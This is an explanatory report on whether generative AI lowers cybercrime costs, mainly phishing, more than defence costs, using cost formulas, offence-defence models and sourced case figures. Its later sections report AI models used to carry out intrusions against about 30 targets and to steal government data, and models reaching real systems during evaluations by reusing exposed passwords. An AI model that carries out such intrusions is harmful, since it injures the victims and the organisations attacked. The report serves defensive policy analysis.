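# Measuring whether generative AI shifts the cost balance between attackers and defenders

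## How phishing and other cybercrime works as a business

Phishing is tricking people into giving up credentials, money or access by posing as someone they trust, such as a bank or a delivery company. Most phishers are after money, and their business has costs. Somebody has to write the messages, put up a fake website and turn stolen passwords into cash. Banks, mail providers and police forces spend money to stop them. Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, code, images or speech on request and agents that use such models to carry out tasks, can do part of the work on both sides. The question is whether it lowers the cost of cybercrime more than the cost of defending against it.

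It is hard to tell whether generative AI shifts the cost balance between attackers and defenders, partly because both use the same technology. A model that can write a convincing fake email from a bank can also help a mail filter recognise one. In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, wrote that recent advances expand what both sides can do, and that no widely accepted framework exists for evaluating these abilities.

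Published figures are also hard to use for measuring costs, because most of them count attacks or add up losses. For example, Shadowserver's *Tycoon 2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Disruption* covers a phishing service for hire that police and technology companies disrupted in March 2026. It reports that Microsoft blocked more than 30 million of the service's emails in a single month, and that partners in the disruption linked the service to an estimated 96,000 victims since 2023. These figures don't include what the service's customers spent per victim or what Microsoft spent on blocking the emails. If AI halved the cost of writing an email, criminals might send more emails, which would raise the count, or they might send the same number and keep the savings, which would leave it unchanged. Loss totals have a similar flaw, since one very rich victim can raise the total without changing anyone's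 costs.

In the 1980s and early 1990s, as Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) recount in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, small numbers of skilled enthusiasts built their own tools. Later a market developed for tools that were hard to use. Buyers needed help, and sellers found they could earn more by selling access and support together as a service, an arrangement researchers call cybercrime-as-a-service. Thomas, Huang and colleagues, in *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, divide this economy into profit centres, which bring in money from victims, and support centres, which sell other criminals what they need, such as hijacked computers or fake accounts. The prices support centres charge are therefore part of the costs of the criminals who buy from them.

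### One campaign, from target to cash

Suppose a criminal wants to steal from customers of a large Dutch bank. Choosing targets takes little effort, because a message to thousands of Dutch phone numbers will reach some of the bank's customers, and other criminals sell lists of numbers and addresses. A campaign against one company's finance department takes more work. Someone has to find out who approves payments and whose name that person would trust. This is mostly reading and note-taking, and generative AI can do much of it.

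The next step is to write the message. *Catching Phishers By Their Bait* (Bijmans, Booij et al., 2021) found two familiar methods of persuasion in Dutch phishing pages. Some pages create urgency, for example with a small extra charge the customer must pay for a waiting parcel. Others rely on an existing relationship, for example with a request that appears to come from a government service the victim already uses. The first page often presents a believable errand without asking for a password, and the victim has begun to trust the site by the time it leads to a fake bank login. Writing these pages in good Dutch takes language skill and time. AI can supply the skill and save the time, and it replaces labour more plainly here than at any other step.

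Sending phishing messages to phones in bulk can involve physical work that a language model cannot do. Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* (2026) describes a group of seven Latvians, arrested in October 2025, who ran a "SIM farm" of 1,200 devices and 40,000 SIM cards. They rented it out for sending bulk messages and opening accounts under false identities, and it was used to open more than 49 million online accounts. To supply such farms, associates travel to countries where they can buy SIM cards in bulk with little or no registration, then carry the cards to the machines.

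The message also needs a website to link to. Few criminals have to build one, because they can get a phishing kit, a ready-made package of fake web pages and scripts that collects what victims type in. Using a kit takes much less programming skill than making a good one. Bijmans and colleagues found sellers on the messaging app Telegram who offered kits for a fixed price, for rent or for free, often with detailed instructions. Some of the free kits were paid ones that somebody had leaked to frustrate the seller. Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, examined 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023 and found that the main components were very similar or even identical across kits. AI can write this kind of code, but copying had already made it cheap, which limits how much more money AI can save criminals.

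A criminal who does not want to run a kit can use phishing-as-a-service, which means renting a working phishing operation with hosting and support. The operators of one such service, Tycoon 2FA, sold it through private Telegram channels, according to Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic. They also bought mass emailing and other services from separate suppliers, according to Technology Record's *Microsoft leads global coalition in coordinated attack against Tycoon 2FA*.

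Anyone who runs a kit independently needs a domain name and a server. Registering a new name costs a little money. Breaking into somebody else's website avoids the fee but takes more effort, and it seems to be the more common choice. Moura, in an analysis of phishing and national domains such as Ireland's .ie, found that 80% of attacks used old domain names, which criminals had probably hijacked. An ordinary hosting company can provide the server until somebody complains, while "bulletproof" hosts deliberately ignore complaints. AI can help with the setup, but the operator still has to pay for hosting.

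Once victims reach the phishing page, the kit collects their passwords automatically. Many accounts also require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. Tycoon 2FA got round this by relaying the login to the real site and capturing the session the victim had just opened. Other frauds depend on conversation. A caller posing as the bank's helpdesk may need to talk to each victim at length, and many of his calls will be wasted. Europol reports that fraud centres increasingly use voice bots to screen victims at high volume before a human operator takes over, so here too AI can do the work of paid staff.

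A criminal with a password or an open session still has to turn it into money he can spend. This step, called cash-out, is much harder than it looks. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, explained why with a thought experiment. If anyone with a password could move money out of an account irreversibly and without trace, any customer could send her own savings to a hidden account, report a theft and demand a refund. A bank that promises refunds cannot allow this, so it has to be able to reverse transfers that need only a password, and to ask for more (a signature, a card, an appearance at the counter) before it makes a payment it cannot reverse.

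Thieves move stolen money through money mules, people who receive it in their own accounts and send it on, often believing they have found a job. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and sends the thief $8,100 by irreversible wire transfer. When the victim reports the theft, the bank refunds her and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who has then lost $8,100. If the mule does not have the money, the bank is left with a bad debt.

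Most mules can be used for only one transfer, so a gang needs a steady supply. Florêncio and Herley cite an estimate by the network company Cisco that stolen credentials might exceed mule capacity by as much as 10,000 to 1. They also argue that thieves who offer bank logins for 5% or less of the money in the accounts presumably have no good way of emptying the accounts themselves.

That evidence is fifteen years old and concerns US consumer accounts, and criminals now have more ways to get money out. Europol describes fraudsters who exploit the rapid sign-up of app-based banks, and launderers who move cryptocurrency through services that hide its origin, though many still need a physical exchange desk to turn it into cash. Even so, *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) summarises the research in a way that is consistent with Florêncio and Herley's argument. It says that criminals can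 get accounts and infrastructure cheaply and in almost any quantity, while ways of getting money out remain scarce and slow to expand. Generative AI can write the job adverts that attract mules, and it may also help criminals pass identity checks, since Hughes and colleagues found forum members discussing faked images and video for that purpose, but it cannot legally hold an account or collect banknotes.

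Generative AI cannot easily replace trust between criminals, who have no courts to enforce their contracts and often cheat one another. Thomas and colleagues describe forums where trusted reviewers test new products, and some communities that interview applicants and ask for references from other criminals. These checks only partly work, and Europol still finds market administrators disappearing with their users' funds. A newcomer with an excellent AI model has no track record, so a money launderer has little reason to deal with him.

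### The layers of defence and who pays for them

Defence cost is everything organisations spend on preventing, detecting and responding to attacks, whether or not an attack comes. No single budget contains it, because a campaign runs into several defences and a different organisation pays at almost every stage.

A filter checks each email first. The mail provider or the victim's employer pays for it, and employees lose some time whenever it holds back a genuine message. Many defences look for patterns that recur across attacks, which works because criminals reuse so much material. Hughes and colleagues warn that AI-written text varies more, which makes this approach less effective. But AI can also sort the suspicious messages that security staff would otherwise read by hand. Texts and adverts don't pass through mail filters, so phone companies and advertising platforms would have to stop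 them. Europol complains that the big platforms have less to fear than banks, which can lose their licences for facilitating financial crime, although EU law allows fines of up to 6% of a platform's worldwide turnover.

If the victim clicks, the browser may check the address against a blocklist, a list of known malicious sites, and show a warning. Browser makers and security companies pay most of the cost, and the public gets the protection free. Lim, Sommese and colleagues call blocklists a primary but reactive defence. Somebody has to notice a phishing site before anyone can list it, and until then people keep entering their passwords. AI can do some of the work of finding and checking these sites.

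A blocked site is still online, and people whose browsers do not show the warning can still reach it. Removing it requires a takedown, in which somebody asks the hosting company, or the registrar that sold the domain name, to shut it off. The impersonated bank often makes the request at its own expense, and the host or registrar pays staff to assess it. The staff cannot approve every request, because the page may sit on a hijacked website, and switching off the whole domain would also take the innocent owner's site offline. AI can collect the evidence and draft the request, but it cannot make an unwilling host comply. Registries can act earlier by restricting who may register a domain. Ireland does this for .ie names, and Moura credits the policy with holding back phishing on new domains there, though it does not stop phishing on hijacked ones. It also means more paperwork for honest applicants.

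Multi-factor authentication makes a stolen password less valuable. The company that runs the account pays to install and support it, and users face a small delay every time they log in. The security company Trend Micro warns that services such as Tycoon 2FA can bypass traditional forms of it. Security keys that work only with the genuine site are one of the forms that resist phishing, but someone has to buy the keys, hand them out and help the people who lose them, and generative AI does little to reduce that work.

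After a thief breaks into an account, the bank's own controls can still protect the money. Banks check the identity of people who open accounts, look for unusual transfers and try to reverse the fraudulent ones. Florêncio and Herley list several thefts from small US businesses in which banks recovered much of the money, including $1.8 million of the $2 million stolen from one firm and $600,000 of the roughly $800,000 stolen from another. Banks pay for these controls, and customers put up with the occasional frozen payment. AI can help staff work through the alerts, but someone must still be accountable for the decision to freeze an account.

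Attacks that get past the controls cause losses to victims, which are counted separately from the cost of defence. The law largely determines who bears these losses. In the United States, when Florêncio and Herley wrote, a Federal Reserve rule called Regulation E limited a consumer's liability for an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50, and most banks refunded the whole amount. The banks recovered the money through fees, so all customers paid a little. A money mule gets no such refund because he authorised the outgoing payment himself. Reimbursement does not stop attacks directly, but it gives banks a reason to spend money on controls. AI can speed up the processing of claims, but this does not reduce the size of the refunds.

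Taxpayers fund the police, and companies increasingly pay for enforcement of their own. Authorities from six countries worked with industry partners to seize 330 domains used by the phishing service Tycoon 2FA. Microsoft brought a civil case in the United States with Health-ISAC, a threat-sharing group for health organisations, and Cloudflare removed the parts of the service that ran on its systems. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* gives the usual reason for targeting infrastructure, which is that police often cannot reach the people behind it to arrest them. The service survived the takedown. Investigators trying to identify operators often need evidence from companies abroad, and Europol reports that the data is often gone by the time they ask for it. AI can help them search what they have seized, but it does not shorten the time a foreign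 court takes to approve a request for more.

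## What a shift in the cost balance means

Comparing an attacker's costs with a defender's comes from the study of war, where scholars call it the offence-defence balance. They hoped it would help explain when states fight, because every state has more reason to fear its neighbours if conquest is cheap. Critics complained that the balance had no accepted definition and that nobody could measure it. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), Glaser and Kaufmann responded by defining it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1.

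Computer networks have no territory to take, so the definition had to be adapted for hacking. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2016) argued that a measurement has to count what an operation is worth as well as what it costs each side. Her main case was Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment. According to a Belfer Center policy brief based on her article, Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than the defenders. Theft is easier to value than sabotage, because most thieves are after money.

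People mean different things by the balance. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists spending, damage, the power to coerce, and inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. He doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. These can also move in different directions. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that states are worst off when attackers have a middling advantage, because they then pay for large armies and still fight large wars. When attack is very easy, wars are more likely but tend to be smaller and quicker. A cost ratio is therefore a poor measure of harm.

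### Why more investment can help attackers first

The balance between attackers and defenders often changes when both sides double their spending, which a ratio such as 3 to 1 doesn't capture. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows why. For example, a wall along a whole border costs twice as much as a wall along half of it but is far more than twice as good, because the enemy can go round the half wall.

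Their example from computing is the search for zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers know about and defenders don't. Take a program with ten undiscovered flaws, and let one unit of effort find one flaw on average. An attacker who finds a flaw can use it only if the defender has missed it. For efforts of up to ten units each, the attacker can expect this many usable flaws:

attacker's effort × (10 − defender's effort) ÷ 10

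If each side puts in one unit of effort, the attacker finds on average 0.9 flaws that the defender has not fixed, since the two will probably find different flaws. That number rises to 2.5 at five units each. It falls back to 0.9 at nine units each, because the defender has fixed nine of the ten flaws, and to zero at ten. So more effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

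Garfinkel and Dafoe also express this as the ratio of the defender's investment to the smallest investment with which the attacker can reach a chosen level of success. A higher ratio means an easier attack. For example, an attacker who wants one usable flaw might need two units of effort against a defender who invests five, a ratio of 2.5, but ten units against a defender who invests nine, a ratio of 0.9. No single figure describes the balance, because it depends on how much the defender already invests.

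The model assumes that the two sides search independently, that no new flaws appear, and that effort stays equally productive until the flaws run out. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the basic pattern held under reasonable changes to these assumptions. They also found that the defender gains if both sides tend to discover the same flaws, as seems plausible if both use similar AI tools.

The pattern depends on the defender eventually being able to cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that defenders can do this in missile defence, because interceptors get in each other's way, and they expect growth in missile numbers on both sides to favour the attacker throughout. They left phishing for later work. In one respect phishing looks more like missile attacks than software flaws, because a phisher can put a removed site back up under another name, while a repaired flaw normally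 stays repaired. Security keys are an exception, since they close off a whole method of stealing logins. But there is no general reason to expect phishing to start favouring defenders once both sides have enough AI.

Defenders also have to make the investment, and Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that many organisations don't. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. A business that doesn't invest gets no benefit from the later part of the curve, however good the defensive tools become.

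### Putting the shift into numbers

On the attacker's side, the basic quantity is cost per success, the attacker's total cost divided by the number of attacks that pay off. For phishing it breaks down as follows:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ (chance of deceiving the victim × conversion rate)

The conversion rate is the share of deceived victims the attacker earns money from. Suppose a message costs one cent, one recipient in a thousand falls for it, and the attacker earns money from one in ten of those. Each success then takes 10,000 messages, which cost $100.

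A criminal's cost per attempt must include a share of his other expenses, including cash-out. If he pays a money mule $900 per successful theft, as in Florêncio and Herley's example, on top of $100 for messages, each success costs him $1,000, or ten cents per message sent. An AI model that halves the cost of the messages reduces the cost per success only to $950. A model that makes the messages twice as convincing has the same effect, provided he can find mules for the extra victims. If he can't, he deceives twice as many people but gets money from only half as large a share of them, so each success still costs $1,000.

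For the defender, the corresponding measure is the cost of holding losses at a fixed level. Losses have to stay fixed because a defender can always save money on security by accepting more theft. For example, a bank that halves its fraud team and refunds twice as many customers hasn't become better at defence.

The shift compares the two savings:

shift = ln(old attacker cost ÷ new attacker cost) − ln(old defender cost ÷ new defender cost)

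Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and "old" and "new" mean without and with generative AI. A positive shift favours attackers, and a negative one favours defenders. Logarithms make a halving of cost (0.69) and a doubling (−0.69) cancel out, and they allow successive savings to be added. If the attacker's cost falls from $1,000 to $950 while the defender's falls from $1 million to $900,000, the shift is 0.051 − 0.105 = −0.054, which slightly favours the defender.

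This is a change in the balance, and it can be positive even where defenders have the advantage. Lohn thinks the change is more useful to study, since policy aims to push the balance towards defence wherever it now stands. It is also easier to estimate. Lohn notes that published cost estimates for offensive operations differ by six orders of magnitude, so a ratio built from them would mean very little. In a comparison over time, an error that affects the old and new costs in the same proportion cancels out. But leaving out a cost that AI doesn't affect, such as hosting, still makes the saving look too big.

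Average cost per success is the right figure for measuring the shift, but marginal cost, the extra cost of attacking one more person, is a better guide to who will become a target, because criminals consider it when deciding whether to attack that person. Suppose a gang pays $1,000 a month for its kit and hosting, plus $50 of labour for each of its 20 paying victims. Its average cost is $100 and its marginal cost is $50. If AI cuts the labour to $5 per victim, the average falls by 45%, to $55, and the marginal cost falls by 90%. People from whom the gang could take only $30 are now worth attacking. Murphy and Stone make a similar argument about poorly defended companies, many of which have escaped so far because attacking them was not worth a skilled person's time.

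Murphy and Stone treat new entrants as a separate effect. AI can help people who could not have carried out an attack before, and their costs can distort the average cost per success. Suppose an experienced gang's cost per success falls from $100 to $80, and a beginner who stayed out because a success would have cost $500 can now manage one for $120. If the two carry out equal numbers of successful attacks, the average cost is still $100, although attacking has become cheaper for both. A fair comparison follows the same kind of attacker over time and counts newcomers separately.

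### When AI speeds up only part of the work

Most experiments with AI measure one task, such as writing an email, and an attack consists of many tasks. Let the task make up a share s of the attacker's total cost, and let AI make it f times cheaper. The rest of the cost, 1 − s, stays as it was, and the task now costs s/f. The new total, as a fraction of the old one, is therefore:

1 − s + s/f

If writing makes up 20% of an attack's cost and AI makes it 20 times cheaper, the total falls to 0.8 + 0.01, or 81% of what it was, a saving of 19%. Even if writing were free, the attacker would save only 20%, because they would still have to pay for the rest. If writing made up 80% of the cost, the same twentyfold improvement would save 76%. The share of the cost that AI can reduce therefore matters at least as much as how good the AI is, but researchers have measured it much less often.

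The same formula applies to defenders. If sorting suspicious messages makes up 30% of a security team's cost and AI makes it three times cheaper, the team's total cost falls to 80%. Compared with the attacker's 19% saving, this gives a shift of about −0.01, which is close to zero. Looking only at the twentyfold gain for attackers and the threefold gain for defenders would suggest a large shift in the attackers' favor.

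The formula assumes that the attacker does the same tasks as before and succeeds equally often. If AI also raises the success rate, each success needs fewer attempts, so the cost of attempts per success falls further. The mule's commission doesn't fall, because the attacker pays it once for every success. AI can also let the attacker replace an expensive step with a different one, in which case the old cost shares no longer apply.

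### Three awkward cases

In the first case, attacks become cheaper but their number stays the same, perhaps because criminals are short of money mules. If nothing has changed for defenders, the shift is positive even though no more people have lost money, because it is a measure of costs rather than losses. The criminals could expand quickly if they found a new way to cash out.

In the second case, both sides save 50%, so the shift is ln 2 − ln 2, or zero. The outcome can still change, because the same budgets now buy twice as much effort. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model with ten flaws, going from two units of effort each to four raises the number of usable flaws from 1.6 to 2.4, while going from five units each to ten leaves the attacker with none. Equal savings can thus help either side, depending on how much effort they start with, so an estimate of the shift should come with some idea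 of how well defended the victims already are.

Finally, defenders might spend more because AI has made spending worthwhile. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year on security and loses $300,000 to fraud. With AI tools, it could hold its losses at $300,000 for $80,000. It decides to spend $120,000 instead, because this reduces its losses to $200,000. Its security budget has risen by 20%, even though the cost of holding losses at $300,000 has fallen by 20%. Someone who looked only at the budget could wrongly conclude that AI had made defence more expensive.

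### How each side responds to the other

So far, each saving has been calculated for an opponent who doesn't adapt. But criminals change their methods when filters improve, and banks change their controls when fraud rises. Two game-theoretic models from 2026 describe what might happen when each side responds to the other.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, considers one attacker and one defender who each decide how much to invest in AI. The attacker's AI does two things in this model. It makes attacks more potent, and it makes the defender's AI less effective, because the attacker can aim it at whatever defences are in place. Bono calls the second effect the adversarial discount. The chance of a breach is the attacker's strength divided by the combined strength of both sides:

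q₀h ÷ [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach before anyone uses AI, and h is the factor by which AI multiplies the attack's potency. The defender's AI investment is d, its effectiveness is δ, and the quality of the warning signals available to it is s. In an invented example, the chance of a breach starts at 20%, and the defender buys enough AI to make δds equal to 1, which lowers the chance to 11%. If the attacker's AI then doubles the potency of his attacks, the chance returns to 20%. If the attacker's AI also halves the effectiveness of the defender's AI, the chance rises to 25%, which is higher than before either side had AI.

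Bono then uses an "arms race ratio" to compare how much one more unit of AI helps each side. The ratio is above 1 when the attacker's extra unit changes the chance of a breach more than the defender's would. It rises as the defender invests, because the attacker then has more defences to weaken. A trial of an AI filter against last year's phishing emails is therefore likely to overstate what the filter will save once criminals have adapted to it.

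The ratio also depends on how many separate systems the defender must protect and whether a warning from one helps protect the others. In Bono's most pessimistic case, the defender has a fixed capacity for handling warnings and spreads it evenly across all the systems. A ratio of 0.5 for a single system then becomes 5 for ten systems that share nothing, but stays at 0.5 if every warning is fully useful everywhere. Bono concludes that sharing warnings can matter more than buying better AI.

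Bono didn't fit the model to data, and the model measures investment in abstract units of AI deployment, so the ratio can't be read as a comparison of dollars. Converting it to dollars would require knowing what a unit costs each side. Bono also argues that when many defenders face the same attacker, each defender's private spending partly pushes the attacker towards the others. That argument goes beyond the formal model, but it is plausible, and it affects how to count defence costs. If one bank's new controls send phishers to another bank, the first bank's losses fall, but total losses may not. The fixed level of loss should therefore be the total across all potential victims.

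The other model is about protecting AI systems against attacks such as malicious prompts, though its reasoning about costs could apply more widely. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026), the defender moves first, which is what "Stackelberg" refers to. The defender chooses, and pays for, how quickly it finds flaws and how quickly it makes repairs after a break-in. The attacker sees these choices and decides how hard to search for a flaw. An attacker who finds the flaw first earns money until the defender repairs the damage.

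The attacker gives up when the defender's speed of discovery multiplied by the speed of repair reaches vr/c. Here v is what the attacker earns per unit of time inside the system, r is how productive his search is, and c is what a unit of search costs him. Deterring him completely may still be too expensive. With the speed of repair held fixed, and existing defences too weak to deter him already, Majumdar and Chavan show that full deterrence is worth buying when

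κ ≤ Lc ÷ 2vr

where κ is the defender's cost of speeding up discovery by one unit and L is the loss per unit of time after a break-in. With their values of L = 8, v = 4 and r = 1, the condition is simply that κ must be no greater than c. If AI halves the attacker's cost, the defender's cost has to halve too, or a defender who was only just willing to pay for deterrence will stop short of it. If AI halves both, the decision is the same as before. It is the relative change in the two costs that counts here, and this is what the shift measures. AI that doubles the productivity of the attacker's search has the same effect as AI that halves its price.

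In one numerical experiment, Majumdar and Chavan varied the attacker's cost, kept the defender's prices fixed and let the defender invest in both discovery and repair. When a unit of search costs the attacker 4 or more, the defender's existing protection is enough, so it buys no more. As attacks get cheaper, the defender spends more, up to about 2.6 when the attacker's cost is 0.6. Below that, complete deterrence is no longer worth the cost. The defender accepts some break-ins and puts more of the money into fast repair, and total spending falls to about 1.7 when the attacker's cost is 0.125. A fall in security spending could therefore mean either that attacks have become too expensive to be worthwhile or that they have become so cheap that defenders no longer try to prevent every break-in.

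Majumdar and Chavan call their parameters "illustrative rather than calibrated to empirical attack data", so the point at which spending peaks in their model is not an estimate for any real company. They also assume that the attacker can see how well defended the target is and commits to his whole search effort in advance. A phisher who sends the same message to a million people knows little about any one of them, and he can stop whenever the campaign loses money.

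## Why AI might help one side more than the other

The formal models take each side's savings from AI as given. Researchers and officials disagree about which side will save more. Most of their arguments rest on claims about how attackers and defenders work, and data could support or refute many of these claims.

### Arguments that AI favours attackers

Attackers can usually tell whether they have succeeded. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), based his argument on this in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, published in September 2026. Martin (2026) summarises the argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw, either works or doesn't, so an automated tool can stop when it succeeds and try something else when it fails. A defender who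 changes a firewall rule, however, may never learn whether the change kept anyone out.

Chismon adds that mistakes do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A failed attack may have no consequences for the attacker, but a bad security update can cut off everyone who works remotely. Someone therefore has to assess each change and take responsibility for it, which limits how much defenders can automate.

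But defenders can do much of their work away from live systems, and some of it gives them an equally clear signal. A developer can attack a test copy of a program, repair the flaw and run the same attack again to see if it fails. Chismon recommends judging each use of automation partly by whether its effects can be reversed. A mail filter's effects can be, because it can hold back a suspicious message and release it later. His argument is therefore stronger for repairs to running systems than for phishing.

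*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems in 23 contests. The defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws, while the attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. Once the defenders also had to keep the systems running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Chismon would expect the defenders' lead to shrink, but the attackers didn't take the lead. Success rates also don't measure costs, since one side may have to spend far more to achieve them.

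The National Academies argue that attack work, such as finding flaws, writing exploits and deceiving people, is easier to compress into fewer steps and less time than defensive work, and they expect this to favour attackers in the near term. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install repairs without breaking anything else. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* reports that in a trial of frontier models in government departments, staff still had to fit the ranking, review and writing of repairs into processes designed for people. AI can also add to defenders' work. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes false but plausible reports of software flaws, which a model can write in seconds and an expert may need hours or days to check.

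This argument is weakened by the fact that the National Academies' examples all come from the early stages of an attack. Cash-out comes later and is harder to speed up. AI can also speed up some defensive work. Withers (2025) notes in *Tipping the Scales*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that automated systems can analyse billions of data points around the clock and respond at machine speed. Defenders can also pool what they learn, which attackers often can't do because they have to work in secret.

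*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research papers and reports of real attacks, and found that AI had influenced attack more than defence. Defenders used AI to detect threats but had not widely adopted it for ranking and repairing flaws. Criminals already used it on a large scale to deceive people, while most AI attacks on software were still research demonstrations. These findings fit the National Academies' argument. However, the review recorded where people used AI rather than how much it saved them, and it predates the models of 2026.

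Murphy and Stone focus mainly on what they call trailing-edge organisations, which have old software and too few security staff. They expect these organisations to adopt AI defences late. Their main example is Equifax, a US credit-reporting company. In March 2017 the makers of a program Equifax used announced a serious flaw and a fix. Staff installed the fix within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and took the records of about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed at the end of July. Auditors had told the company years earlier to keep an accurate inventory of its systems. AI that wrote fixes faster would not have helped, because the fix already existed, but AI that kept track of the company's software might have.

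In November 2026, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that "tech on the cheap" had left UK organisations exposed to AI that uncovers old weaknesses. But a company can benefit from AI without adopting it. If a large email provider uses AI to improve its filter, every customer gets the improvement, including those with no security staff. Murphy and Stone accept that some protection reaches firms this way, but reply that many firms also run their own software, which no provider looks after. That reply is stronger for software flaws than for phishing, where mail providers and browser makers do much of the filtering and blocking.

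Withers also worries about the cost of running the best models. Ordinary security software costs little more to run on a thousand machines than on one, but an advanced model uses expensive computing power each time it runs. Suppose a thorough AI check costs $100 per system and a company has 1,000 systems. Checking all of them costs $100,000, while an attacker can pick ten and check them for $1,000. In phishing, the attacker pays for a model to write one message, but the mail provider must check all the genuine messages too.

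Withers raises the main counterargument himself: the price of any given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. After a tenfold fall, the company in the example would pay $10,000 and the attacker $100. Both have saved 90%, so the shift is zero, but the company may now be willing to check everything. A software supplier can also check a program once for all its customers. Withers replies that the newest models stay expensive and do better the longer they run, so a rich attacker could still examine a few targets more thoroughly than their owners can. This is a serious concern for a power grid, but probably less so for a bank's customers, whom criminals can deceive with much cheaper models.

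### Arguments that AI favours defenders

The National Academies expect AI to make a much stronger defence possible in the longer term. Many organisations now check their security periodically. With AI, they could continuously search for flaws, repair them and watch for intruders, using an up-to-date picture of their own systems that an attacker can't easily get. Developers can also repair a program before anyone else has it. Murphy and Stone mention a flaw that Google found with AI in SQLite, a widely used database program, and fixed before release. In Witts (2026), *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, the NCSC's director of operations reports that AI is finding flaws within the UK government that would once have taken weeks or months to find.

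The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that attackers can use the same search tools. A published repair doesn't protect people who haven't installed it, and Murphy and Stone expect AI to help attackers turn descriptions of flaws into working exploits more quickly. Withers also doubts that searching will ever find every flaw, because complex software contains a practically inexhaustible number of them. If he is right, defenders may never reach the point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model where more effort on both sides helps them. The argument is also weaker for phishing, because a bank can't correct its customers' judgement before it opens their accounts, although it can replace their passwords with something harder to steal.

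Defenders can also slow attackers down. In a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, Lohn lists nine arguments that AI favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders. CSET concludes that defenders could gain more from AI by imposing delays and other obstacles, provided AI performs defensive tasks reliably and defenders keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. For example, a bank could hold every large payment to a new recipient for 24 hours. A criminal with an AI agent may reach the payment screen in two minutes instead of two hours, but he still has to wait a day, during which the bank can look for signs of fraud. The hold also delays payments by honest customers.

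CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises a later article in which Lohn warns that adaptive, large-scale AI attackers could break down "defence in depth", the practice of placing several barriers one behind another. A barrier that works mainly because it is tedious to get past may not work against software, which doesn't get tired. A 24-hour hold would still delay an attacker, because no amount of work makes the hold shorter.

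Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, makes the most direct case for defenders. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (2026), he argues that AI makes attackers more efficient, meaning they can carry out more attacks faster, but can make skilled attackers less effective, meaning less reliable at getting in, producing the intended result and avoiding detection. He thinks AI models are bad at deception, which attackers depend on, but good at detection, which defenders depend on. He expects the defenders' advantage to grow with the stakes, because organisations with more to lose tend to have larger networks and therefore more data for AI to analyse.

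Maschmeyer examines a 2025 campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude models against about 30 targets. AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tasks, but the campaign succeeded against only a few targets. The group relied almost entirely on known tools, which well-equipped defenders can recognise, and the model sometimes invented passwords. In another case, hackers used AI to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. They had to guide the models with more than 1,000 prompts, and a month earlier another group without AI had taken more than 15 times as much data.

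*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI needn't be an expert hacker to help attackers, because they already accept repeated failure when each attempt is cheap. Suppose a skilled team spends $10,000 on an attack that works half the time, so each success costs $20,000 on average. If an AI agent costs $500 per attempt and works only one time in ten, each success costs $5,000, a quarter as much, even though the attacks are much less reliable. This calculation applies best to criminals who don't mind which company they rob. A spy agency that needs to enter one particular ministry may get only one chance before the ministry notices.

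Maschmeyer's claim about stealth is also disputed. In *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues expect a "detection gap" between AI attack agents and traditional attack methods. Maschmeyer's account of what models can do may also be out of date, since the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* later, in December 2026. According to Martin, models from four companies reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. That supports Maschmeyer's view that AI does simple things at scale, but it also shows that simple methods can be enough to reach real-world systems.

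### Why the gap might shrink instead

In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks* (USENIX, 2024), Garg and Dev expect AI to help whichever side is behind. They compare two situations. In one, an attacker emails every employee and needs only one to click. In the other, the company uses "zero trust", which means checking everyone at each stage, so the attacker has to get past several barriers in a row.

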